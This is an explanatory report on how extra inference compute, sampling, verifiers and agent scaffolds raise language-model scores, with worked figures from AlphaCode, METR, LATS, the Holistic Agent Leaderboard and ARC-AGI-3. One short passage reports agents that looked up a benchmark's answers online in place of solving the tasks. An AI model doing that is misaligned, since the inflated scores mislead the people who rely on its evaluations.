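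A benchmark mixes problems of different difficulty, so its average rises more slowly than the score on any one problem. The table shows an invented benchmark with four equally sized groups of problems.

| Attempts | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.0001 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
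| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

After the first ten attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 25 points because the model can solve another group of problems. The average therefore rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. About the same gain takes 90 extra attempts when going from 10 to 100, but 9,000 when going from 1,000 to 10,000.

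A long run of failures doesn't prove that p is zero. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that a 32-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Given another 128 attempts at each, the model solved 19.0 per cent of them. If all the problems were equally hard, its success rate would be about one in 600 attempts.

### When the most common answer wins

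If a model answers a two-choice question correctly with probability 0.6, a majority vote of three samples is right with probability 0.648. This is the sum of the probabilities that all three samples are right (0.6³ = 0.216) and that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). Five samples raise the total to 0.683. If the model is right with probability only 0.4, adding samples makes the majority vote less likely to be right.

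| Samples | Vote is right if p = 0.6 | Vote is right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A second sample adds nothing, since two votes that disagree leave a tie. After that, each further pair adds less than the one before.

With enough samples, majority voting returns the model's most common answer, so it makes the model worse on any problem where a wrong answer is more common than the right one. The right answer can win with less than half the votes. If it appears in 30 per cent of samples, it wins when the wrong answers are scattered but loses when one of them appears in 40 per cent. In the second case, a large vote is almost never right, even though pass@10 is 97 per cent.

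On a benchmark, these gains and losses partly cancel. Suppose 60 of 100 two-answer questions have p = 0.6 and the other 40 have p = 0.4. One sample scores 52 per cent on average, and a vote of five scores 54 per cent. More samples can't raise the average score above 60 per cent, because the right answer is the more common one on only 60 of the questions.

Majority voting over chains of thought comes from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They reused the worked examples that Wei and colleagues had written for chain-of-thought prompting, sampled 40 answers per question, and averaged the results over ten runs. The baseline was one answer from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the likeliest next token. On GSM8K, the scores changed as follows:

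| Model | One greedy answer | Vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3, later Codex version (175 billion) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The weakest model gained the least, perhaps because its most common answer was seldom the right one. The largest PaLM model gained less on commonsense questions, for example 1.7 points on CommonsenseQA and 6.3 on StrategyQA.

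For PaLM on GSM8K, 39 extra answers added 17.9 points, an average of slightly under half a point each, though the early ones added more. Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples, because they found that this gave most of the gain in most cases. On AQuA's algebra problems, UL2 scored 19.7 per cent with one random sample, 24.9 with five, 25.3 with ten and 26.9 with forty. Its greedy answer scored 23.6, so going from one sample to five mostly recovered the accuracy lost by sampling at random. The spread between runs was about 2.5 points, so the smaller gains beyond five samples are uncertain.

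A majority vote over 40 answers uses up to 40 times as much inference compute as one answer. The multiplier may be lower because the answers share a prompt, which a server can process once. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens each, one answer takes 1,100 tokens and 40 answers take 5,000, about 4.5 times as many. Wang and colleagues found that the sampled answers agreed more often on questions the model got right. A system could therefore save compute by stopping when the first few answers agree.

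### When a verifier chooses

With a perfect verifier, best-of-n sampling would match pass@n, and even a rare right answer would win. Real verifiers make mistakes, and these set a ceiling. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and can't tell the accepted answers apart. As the number of samples grows, the chance of submitting a right answer approaches

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

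If p is 0.1 and the verifier accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, the limit on accuracy is 69 per cent. On a harder problem with p = 0.01, the limit with the same verifier is only 17 per cent, although a thousand samples would almost certainly include a right answer. Harder problems need a much more accurate verifier. To reach 90 per cent on this one, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 900.

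Most verifiers give scores, and with a poor one, extra samples can eventually lower accuracy, as Halder and Pehlevan found.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed both the gain and the decline. They introduced GSM8K in the same paper and used 7,500 of its problems for training:

1. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems, to act as the generator.
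2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers marked each solution by its final answer alone.
3. They trained a separate model of the same size to predict these marks. This was the verifier.
4. On each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one with the highest score.

With this method, a 6-billion-parameter generator outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the benefit with making the model about 30 times larger. That is close to the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of over 26 in the 2023 survey, which put the inference multiplier at 200.

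Accuracy rose until the verifier had 400 solutions to choose from, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues think the larger samples contained more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. They used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with much less compute. They also took a vote among several of the top-rated solutions, which makes the result depend less on a single high score.

Extra samples also have to differ from one another to be useful. As Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the generator for longer, its single answers improved, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell, because it had become overconfident and its solutions were too similar. They therefore stopped after two passes through the training problems.

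The paper also extended a straight line through the fine-tuned models' scores and estimated that reaching 80 per cent with larger models alone would take 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. That estimate greatly overstated the training required. The Codex version of GPT-3 that Wang and colleagues tested scored 78 per cent with 175 billion parameters and 40 votes. Voting supplied 18 of those points, and better training and chain-of-thought prompting explain much of the rest.

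The gain from extra samples also depends on how strictly a system follows its verifier. In Halder and Pehlevan's mathematical model, a lower temperature makes the system favour high scores more strongly, and best-of-n is the extreme case in which it always takes the top-scoring sample. With a perfect verifier, the squared error of best-of-n falls as 1/n². But a lower temperature narrows the range of verifiers for which more samples always help, so a system with an imperfect verifier can do better by following the scores less strictly. Halder and Pehlevan also found a best temperature in experiments on GSM8K, with models including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model.

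### A million programs for one problem

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, drew up to a million samples per problem. Programming contests judge each submission with hidden tests and penalize wrong ones, so the researchers measured n@k, the share of problems solved when a system writes k programs and submits n of them. Pass@k is the special case where it submits all k. The researchers mostly used 10@k.

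AlphaCode generated half its programs in Python and half in C++, and randomised the topics and difficulty ratings in the prompt, to keep the programs varied. More than 99 per cent of them failed the problem's example tests. Thousands could still remain, so the system grouped those by behaviour before choosing ten.

With the 41-billion-parameter model, this method solved the following share of the validation problems:

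| Programs per problem | Problems solved | Gain | Gain per 1,000 extra programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21.0% | – | – |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 5.2 points | 0.58 points |
| 100,000 | 31.8% | 5.6 points | 0.06 points |
| 1,000,000 | 34.2% | 2.4 points | 0.003 points |

Each extra program helped about 200 times less in the last step than in the first. Part of the problem was choosing which programs to submit. Given a million attempts, the model wrote at least one program that passed the example tests for 92 per cent of problems, but solved only about a third. For some problems no program was correct, but Li and colleagues also found a large gap between their selection method and a perfect one. When they submitted ten programs at random without filtering, generating more samples made no difference.

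Even the hidden tests can accept incorrect programs, which makes pass@k too high. In earlier collections of programming problems, Li and colleagues found that 30 to 60 per cent of the programs that passed every test were incorrect. Additional tests reduced this to 4 per cent in their own collection. Each extra program a system submits is another chance for an incorrect one to pass.

Davidson and colleagues used AlphaCode to calculate a CEG for the extra samples alone. The 300-million-parameter model with a million samples solved more problems than the 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand. The table gives the compute for this comparison, assuming both models write programs of the same length.

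| | Small model | Large model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 284 million | 8.7 billion | large model 31× |
| Training tokens | 354 billion | 1,250 billion | large model 3.5× |
| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 6.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6.5 × 10²² FLOP | large model 108× |
| Programs per problem | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | small model 1,000× |
| Inference compute per problem, for each token of program length | 5.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP | small model 33× |

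The small model used about a hundredth of the larger model's training compute, for a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of over 100. It wrote a thousand times as many programs, but each took only 1/31 of the compute, so it used 33 times as much inference compute per problem. An extra 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute therefore replaced 2.0 orders of magnitude of training compute, or about 0.75 orders of magnitude of inference for each one of training.

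FLOP counts are a poor guide to how much chip time these samples take. Li and colleagues used a form of attention that moves less data to and from memory. With this method, a chip generated 13 times as many programs per second as with standard attention at about the same number of parameters, and the share of problems solved barely changed. Even at this faster rate of 4.74 programs per second, the 1-billion-parameter model would take about 59 chip-hours to generate a million programs for one problem.

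Better models also gained more from additional samples. The 9- and 41-billion-parameter models both solved 16.9 per cent of problems with a thousand samples and no grouping. Increasing the number of samples to a million added 13.2 points for the smaller model and 14.9 for the larger one, although Li and colleagues had stopped training the larger one early. They see better models as a way to avoid the exponential growth in samples needed for higher scores, because a model that improves faster with more samples can reach the same score with far fewer.

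### What cheap checking adds

Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves to the AlphaCode results to estimate how much training compute sampling can replace. If the system can test every program, the curve eventually reaches 100 per cent. If it can submit only ten, the curve levels off lower, at a height that depends on how much training the model has had.

| Case | Training compute saved | Extra inference compute | Exchange rate |
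|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample can be tested | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | 2 |
| Only ten can be submitted | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | 1.45 |

Easy checking mainly extends the range over which extra samples can substitute for training compute. The rate of substitution is slightly worse over the longer range. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen such a long range only for programming problems and formal proofs. They expect few economically important tasks to allow it, but name hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

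They have little confidence in the larger figure. They got it by extending the curve over twice the range of the data, and their estimates vary. Near perfect accuracy, one part of the report gives 4 OOM of training compute for 6 of inference compute, and another part gives 3 to 4 for 5 to 6. When they applied the same model to Minerva's mathematics results, pass@k stopped rising after a certain number of samples, and they suspect programming scores would do the same.

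The estimate for ten submissions is also rough. The pair of AlphaCode models above saved 2 OOM of training compute for 1.5 OOM more inference compute under the same limit, twice the saving in the fitted curve. That pair may be unusually favourable, and the curve is fitted to data that cover only a few orders of magnitude. Both results suggest that sampling can replace some training without an easy way to check samples, but over a much smaller range than 6 OOM.

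### Comparisons at equal budgets

Comparing 40 or 100 samples with a single answer shows that sampling helps, but not that it is the best use of the compute. Showing that requires comparing sampling with alternatives that use the same amount of compute.

Varied reasoning evidently matters more than the number of votes. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing methods with equal numbers of answers. On AQuA, a vote over ten random samples from UL2 scored 25.3 per cent, while beam search with ten beams scored 16.1, lower than with one beam. In another test, LaMDA answered each GSM8K question 40 times, with the prompt's examples in a different order each time and greedy decoding throughout. A vote over these answers scored 19.2 per cent, barely above the 17.1 for one answer, while a vote over 40 random samples from a single prompt scored 27.7.

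Cobbe and colleagues didn't compare their verifier with majority voting at equal compute, so their experiment doesn't show which would have done better. Scoring a solution with a verifier as large as the generator takes about as much compute as writing it, so majority voting could use about 200 samples with the compute that best-of-100 needs.

A more recent test shows how much the result can depend on the baseline. Labiad and colleagues re-examined GuidedSampling, in which one model suggests ideas for solving a problem and another writes solutions based on them. The original study reported that this beat plain repeated sampling, but its baseline chose each token only from the most likely candidates that together held half the probability, which made the samples too similar. Labiad and colleagues loosened this setting for both methods and gave each 100 answers per problem. They tested all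 25 pairings of five Qwen2.5 models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on 500 MATH problems. Pass@50 with guidance ranged from 2.2 percentage points below plain sampling to 0.1 above it.

Plain sampling already solved between 89 and 96 per cent of these problems, so guidance could add little. Labiad and colleagues therefore improved the method to suggest up to ten ideas at once and tested it on problems that the answering model had failed 100 times. Ideas from a 7-billion-parameter model raised the 32-billion-parameter model's pass@50 from 11.8 to 20.6 per cent. The smallest model's ideas helped less and sometimes made results worse.

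Labiad and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 7-billion-parameter model to suggest more useful ideas. On the 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, its pass@128 rose from 19.0 per cent with plain sampling to 39.2 per cent. The pass@k formula implies that plain sampling would need at least 300 attempts to reach that score, and probably many more because some problems are much harder than others.

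The budgets in this comparison count only the larger model's answers. A list of ideas as long as one answer takes the smaller model about 0.2 per cent of the compute that the larger model uses to write 128 answers. Training the smaller model takes much more compute, because the larger model has to write a batch of answers to score each list the smaller model tries. The doubled score is also a pass@k result, so it applies to tasks where someone can recognize a right answer. With majority voting, even much better ideas help only if the right answer becomes the most common one.

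## How are tools and agent scaffolds measured when the bare model cannot do the task?

A scaffold's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is undefined when no amount of training compute would let the bare model match the scaffolded model's score. For example, on a task to diagnose and repair a server that has stopped responding, a language model with a scaffold might score 40 per cent. Without the scaffold, a model of any size scores zero because it can describe a repair but can't run a command.

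Measuring the compute saved doesn't help either, because the saving is infinite for every scaffold. The enhanced model would only have to match the bare model's score of zero, which a model with no training can do.

For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many of the scaffolds in their 2023 survey. These included Voyager, which plays Minecraft by writing small programs and storing them for reuse, and a GPT-4 system that plans chemical syntheses and carries them out with laboratory hardware. They could estimate CEGs for Toolformer and WebGPT because a plain model can at least attempt the questions those systems answer.

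### The survey's estimates for search scaffolds

A plain model can also attempt HumanEval, where it only has to write a short program, so the survey could estimate a CEG for LATS (Language Agent Tree Search). This scaffold writes several versions of a program, tests them, has the model reflect on the failures, and uses the results to choose which version to develop further. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. OpenAI hasn't published either model's training compute, but common estimates were 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, so the CEG was over 10.

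The estimated inference multiplier of 80 comes from LATS's settings. LATS samples 5 candidates at each of up to 8 levels and calls the model twice per candidate, once to write it and once to reflect on it, or 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 calls.

The survey's other estimate for LATS, a CEG of about 400 on the HotpotQA question-answering benchmark, is much weaker. LATS scored 71 and ReAct, a simpler scaffold, scored 32, a difference of 39 points. With plain prompting, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 and had used about ten times the training compute. If each further tenfold increase also added 15 points, a gain of 39 points would require 10^(39/15) ≈ 400 times the compute.

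This calculation divides a gain between two scaffolds by a slope measured without any scaffold, but models might improve faster or slower with scale when they can search for information. The slope also comes from only two models. If their scores had been 20 points apart, the CEG would have been about 90, and with a 10-point gap it would have been about 8,000.

Davidson and colleagues did not estimate a CEG for Tree of Thoughts because there was too little data. In this scaffold, the model proposes and rates partial solutions, and a search program decides which to pursue. Its developers tested it on three new tasks, including the Game of 24, where the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. The search visited about 70 partial solutions and called the model about four times for each, for a total of about 280 calls. Each call is shorter than a full chain of thought, so Davidson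 and colleagues put the inference multiplier at over 100.

### A basic scaffold as the baseline

Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agent architectures with one another instead of with a bare model, which can make the CEG meaningful again. Researchers would run a basic scaffold with models trained on different amounts of compute, draw a curve through the scores, and use it to estimate how much training compute the basic scaffold's model would need to match a better scaffold. The result would depend on the baseline, since a tool that the basic scaffold already includes would add nothing to the measured gain.

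Such a calculation must compare different scaffolds on the same model, and different models in the same scaffold. METR (2024) made both comparisons with OpenAI's models. The organisation tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after an evaluation.

It assembled 195 tasks that it had not used to develop its agents, such as building a small web server, repairing faulty servers and answering hard science questions with the help of the web. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point success rates had levelled off. METR built four scaffolds:

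- The basic scaffold let the model run Bash commands and Python code.
- A chat version used OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls.
- A third version added web browsing, file editing, image input and tools for structured reasoning.
- The most advanced version also generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a reward model rated highest. METR had trained the reward model on 8,947 human ratings.

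The table gives the main results for GPT-4, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 after pre-training only | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 release | Most advanced | 38% ± 6 |

METR puts the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 points, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added to METR's most advanced agent. METR's work on scaffolds added only 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

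As a rough conversion, if the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 took ten times the training compute and added 26 points, then an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(8/26), or about 2. A true gain between 0 and 16 points would give a CEG between 1 and 4. The slope again comes from two models whose training compute isn't public. METR had also tuned its scaffolds mostly for GPT-4, which probably widened the gap between the models and would make the CEG too low.

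METR lists other reasons for caution. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained GPT-4, so better prompting might have reduced the gain from post-training. It included some kinds of task only after an agent based on a later GPT-4 model had solved at least one task of that kind, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. On the other hand, it could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service and left many known techniques untried, so larger gains from elicitation may have been possible.

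### Complex agents against simple retries

METR gave every agent the same token budget. The developers of new scaffolds often compared them with a single answer instead, so a scaffold could look good simply because it made more attempts. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested this on HumanEval. They re-ran LATS and two other scaffolds: Reflexion, which has the model reflect on a failed program before trying again, and LDB, which has a model debug it. They compared these with three simple methods that use the example tests supplied with each problem:

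- **Retry** calls the model up to five times and stops when a program passes the tests.
- **Warming** does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, on later attempts.
- **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time a program fails.

The table shows results for the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the total cost of running all 164 problems.

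| System | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one answer | 75.2% | $0.04 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 77.4% | $8.97 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 80.2% | $8.29 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 83.5% | $360.02 |
| GPT-4, one answer | 86.5% | $2.94 |
| Escalation | 87.6% | $0.42 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 88.8% | $3.95 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 90.6% | $3.88 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 91.2% | $9.31 |

Warming cost only a third more than answering once, because it stopped as soon as a program passed. LDB scored 0.6 points higher than warming but cost more than twice as much, and its lead is smaller than the variation between runs, which was 2 to 4 points for most systems. Escalation scored slightly higher than GPT-4's single answers at about a seventh of the cost.

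These results also undermine the survey's CEG of over 10 for LATS. In this test, LATS with GPT-3.5 scored 9 points below plain GPT-4 instead of above it. It beat plain GPT-3.5 by 2.2 points at about 200 times the cost, a gain that linear interpolation between the two plain models converts to a CEG of about 1.6. The conditions differed, since the original LATS evaluation used only a subset of HumanEval, and Kapoor and colleagues marked one problem outside that subset as wrong because the agent was still running after five hours. But one problem in 164 is worth only 0.6 points, so it can't explain the reversal.

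LATS cost about 120 times as much as a single answer with GPT-4 and about 220 times as much with GPT-3.5. Both ratios are higher than the survey's estimate of 80 for the inference multiplier.

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown planning, reflection or debugging caused the gains reported on HumanEval. They leave open whether such methods help with harder programming tasks. Retrying also depends on having tests to check each attempt. METR left out Reflexion and LATS because its tasks didn't allow repeated submissions with feedback.

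A developer can also design a scaffold to cost less. Kapoor and colleagues searched for prompts that let a HotpotQA agent use fewer tokens without losing accuracy. With GPT-3.5, the search cost about $2.70 once and cut the cost of 100 questions from 38 cents to 17 cents. It paid for itself after about 1,275 questions, compared with a standard way of choosing the prompt's examples that costs almost nothing to run.

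The way a benchmark groups its questions can hide how much money retrieval saves. NovelQA asks about 2,300 questions on 88 novels. GPT-4 got 68 per cent right both when it read the whole novel and when it saw only retrieved passages. Reading the novels cost $99.80 and retrieval cost $52.80, but the first figure assumes that the model reads each novel once and answers all the questions about it together. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that asking the questions one at a time, as a reader might, would cost about $2,590, which is about 50 times the cost of retrieval rather than twice.

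### Leaderboards that report cost

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a larger project from the same Princeton group, provides shared infrastructure for reporting agents' costs. The group ran nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. For each benchmark, the leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the Pareto frontier, the agents with the best accuracy at each level of spending.

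The most expensive model was on that frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. Higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the researchers counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars, because its tokens were expensive.

The team compared a general-purpose scaffold with scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which requires reproducing published research, and in 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of those 24 comparisons, so measuring accuracy alone would have understated its merits.

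The project's most striking example of a scaffold's effect on cost is harder to interpret. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 in a scaffold called BrowserUse cost $1,577, while GPT-5 in a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, with accuracies only two points apart. Because the agents used different models as well as different scaffolds, the ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

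Tools can also inflate a score. The researchers identified eight cases in which an agent found a benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. They discarded the results of one customer-service scaffold because the worked examples in its prompt included test questions. Other faults lower scores. On three benchmarks, agents met a crashed browser, a missing file or a similar obstacle in about 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. A measured scaffold gain can therefore come from leaked answers or repaired bugs as well as better use of the model.

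There are few curves from which to read a CEG, partly because evaluations are expensive. A proper curve would need several models of known training compute in each scaffold. The web-browsing benchmark cost over $450 per evaluation on average, and the team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 because running it would have cost about $20,000. Newer tools are designed to reduce this expense. *ParEvalLayer* (2026) checks whether the results of an unfinished evaluation already support a comparison or more tasks are needed. It also lists several newer test suites that record resource use along with scores.

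### A harness that raises the score and lowers the cost

In September 2026, the effect of a scaffold became central to interpreting a prominent result on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses (another word for scaffolds) and described the tests in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

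The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between requests, it keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can continue them.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
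|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The best Standard run scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098, and the best Provider Adapter run scored 99.9 per cent for $18,817. At the same reasoning effort, the adapter cut the cost by 34 to 60 per cent, so its inference multiplier, measured in money, was below 1. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens and took about a quarter of the time. A likely reason is that in the Standard harness the model has to work out again whatever it left out of its notes.

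The adapter's score gain also depends on reasoning effort, ranging from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter without extra reasoning than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. It also criticises a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because the scores came from different tests.

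Both harnesses let the model play, so there is no zero-baseline problem. But converting the adapter's gain into training compute would require several related models with known training compute and Standard scores ranging up to nearly 100 per cent. Because the adapter's score is so close to the maximum, the benchmark also can't show how much more the adapter might have improved the model.

The choice of baseline harness is also arguable. One could say that the adapter enhances the model or that the Standard harness handicaps it by discarding its reasoning. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies and the adapter to show what a model can do with its provider's own features, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports results under both. In a further test, Astra could also write and run code, and it built search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize treats those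 results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### Can training replace the scaffold?

Expressing a scaffold's gain as training compute suggests that more training could produce the same ability without the scaffold. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) tested a direct way to do this by running a model inside a scaffold, recording every step, and training a separate student model to reproduce the whole record by itself.

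The first experiments used tiny models of about 680,000 parameters on two tasks, writing correctly nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box onto a target. One scaffold undid steps that a checker marked as unpromising. The other used A* search, a standard method for finding a short path. Student models trained on recorded runs never matched the original model with its scaffold when they were the same size as that model. On Sokoban, increasing the number of runs from 1,000 to 20,000 barely changed the result, and longer training added only a few points.

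Larger students did better. With the backtracking scaffold, the largest ones outperformed the original model with its scaffold on Sokoban. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 points for the smallest student to 13 for the largest. Longer reasoning also helped. On arithmetic problems that take 20 steps, a model that had learned to write out 19 or 20 steps matched a scaffolded model, while models that had learned only short chains did far worse.

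Some of the scaffolds used information from outside the model. In the arithmetic test, a perfect checker compared each proposed step with the correct one, but the student had no checker when it worked alone. Part of the gap may therefore come from the checker's information rather than from repeated model calls.

Gai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a student can fail. In their example, the task is to decide whether any route connects one place to another on a map of N places joined by one-way roads. The scaffold uses the model only to check whether a road runs directly from one place to another. It keeps a list of the places reached so far and extends it until nothing new appears. This takes at most N² checks and memory proportional to N.

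A student has to answer the whole question from the map. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and under standard assumptions about its numerical precision, one pass through it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve using simple logic gates and majority-vote gates. The route question is among the hardest in another class, NL, which contains the problems that a machine with very little memory can solve if it may guess. Most complexity theorists believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can answer the route question correctly for every map in one pass.

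A short chain of thought doesn't remove this limit. If its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the number of possible chains stays small enough for a fixed-depth circuit to check them all at once. With two possible tokens and ten steps, for example, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 chains. The proof doesn't cover much longer chains, which can let a transformer solve harder problems.

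For the CEG, this means that bare models' scores could level off below a scaffold's score, even on tasks that a bare model can attempt. More training data would not remove the limit if the model had to answer quickly. But the theorem is about the hardest cases as inputs grow without bound, so it doesn't give the input size at which a real model would fail. It also has little bearing on reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

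The team also tested a more realistic scaffold on competition mathematics, using Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. The scaffold had the model write several solutions and combine them in stages. With 85 calls, the model solved 43.6 per cent of the problems, compared with about 31 per cent when it answered once without the scaffold. Students of the same size levelled off near 36 per cent. A student with 4 billion parameters beat the scaffolded smaller model, but it may not have learned the scaffold's method, since larger models are usually better at mathematics anyway.

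If the two Qwen models were trained on the same amount of text, the larger one took about 2.4 times as much compute to train. By this measure, the scaffold's gain in that test was equivalent to less than a 2.4-fold increase in training compute. The student model still needed some of the scaffold's extra inference compute, because it learned to write out the separate attempts before its final solution in one long answer.

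That length can make the training impossible. Gai and colleagues tried the same kind of scaffold on QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for mathematical proofs. Versions with five to seven calls did not clearly help. A version with 40 calls did help, but its full record was about 1.4 million tokens long, more than five times what the model can process at once.

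## How much of a reasoning model's gain comes from training and how much from longer answers?

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought without the prompting that Wei and colleagues had to use, because its developer trained it to. After pre-training, the model attempts difficult problems, mostly in fields like mathematics and programming where software can check the answer. Reinforcement learning then makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI introduced the first widely known model of this kind, o1, in 2024.

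Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so the gain comes entirely from the prompt and the extra text. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, an ordinary model. Training o1 changed the parameters, which used some training compute once, and o1 also writes much more before it answers, which uses more inference compute every time. When o1 scores higher than GPT-4o, we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

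The training took little compute in the early models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, an open model with scores close to o1's, took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20 per cent of the compute used to pre-train its base model. The share was below 1 per cent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and below 0.01 per cent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But both had first been trained on reasoning generated by other reasoning models, so their figures leave out much of the compute behind their abilities.

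### The gain as extra pre-training

Anson Ho and Arden Berg, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the whole change from ordinary model to reasoning model. They fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models and used it to estimate how much pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. For o1 at its highest reasoning setting, the CEG on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Early reasoning models also had CEGs on the order of 10 on the hardest level of MATH and on Mock AIME, a practice version of a mathematics competition.

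Users can turn "extended thinking" on or off in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which makes it possible to study the effects of training and longer answers separately. Ho and Berg assumed that the model is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The CEGs were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10, and were generally higher with a larger token budget. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, the CEG on Mock AIME was four times the CEG on GPQA Diamond.

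They attributed the CEG of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking to training. They then divided the CEG with extended thinking by this number and attributed the result to longer answers. The two parts were roughly equal. Because CEGs multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain, for example, would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

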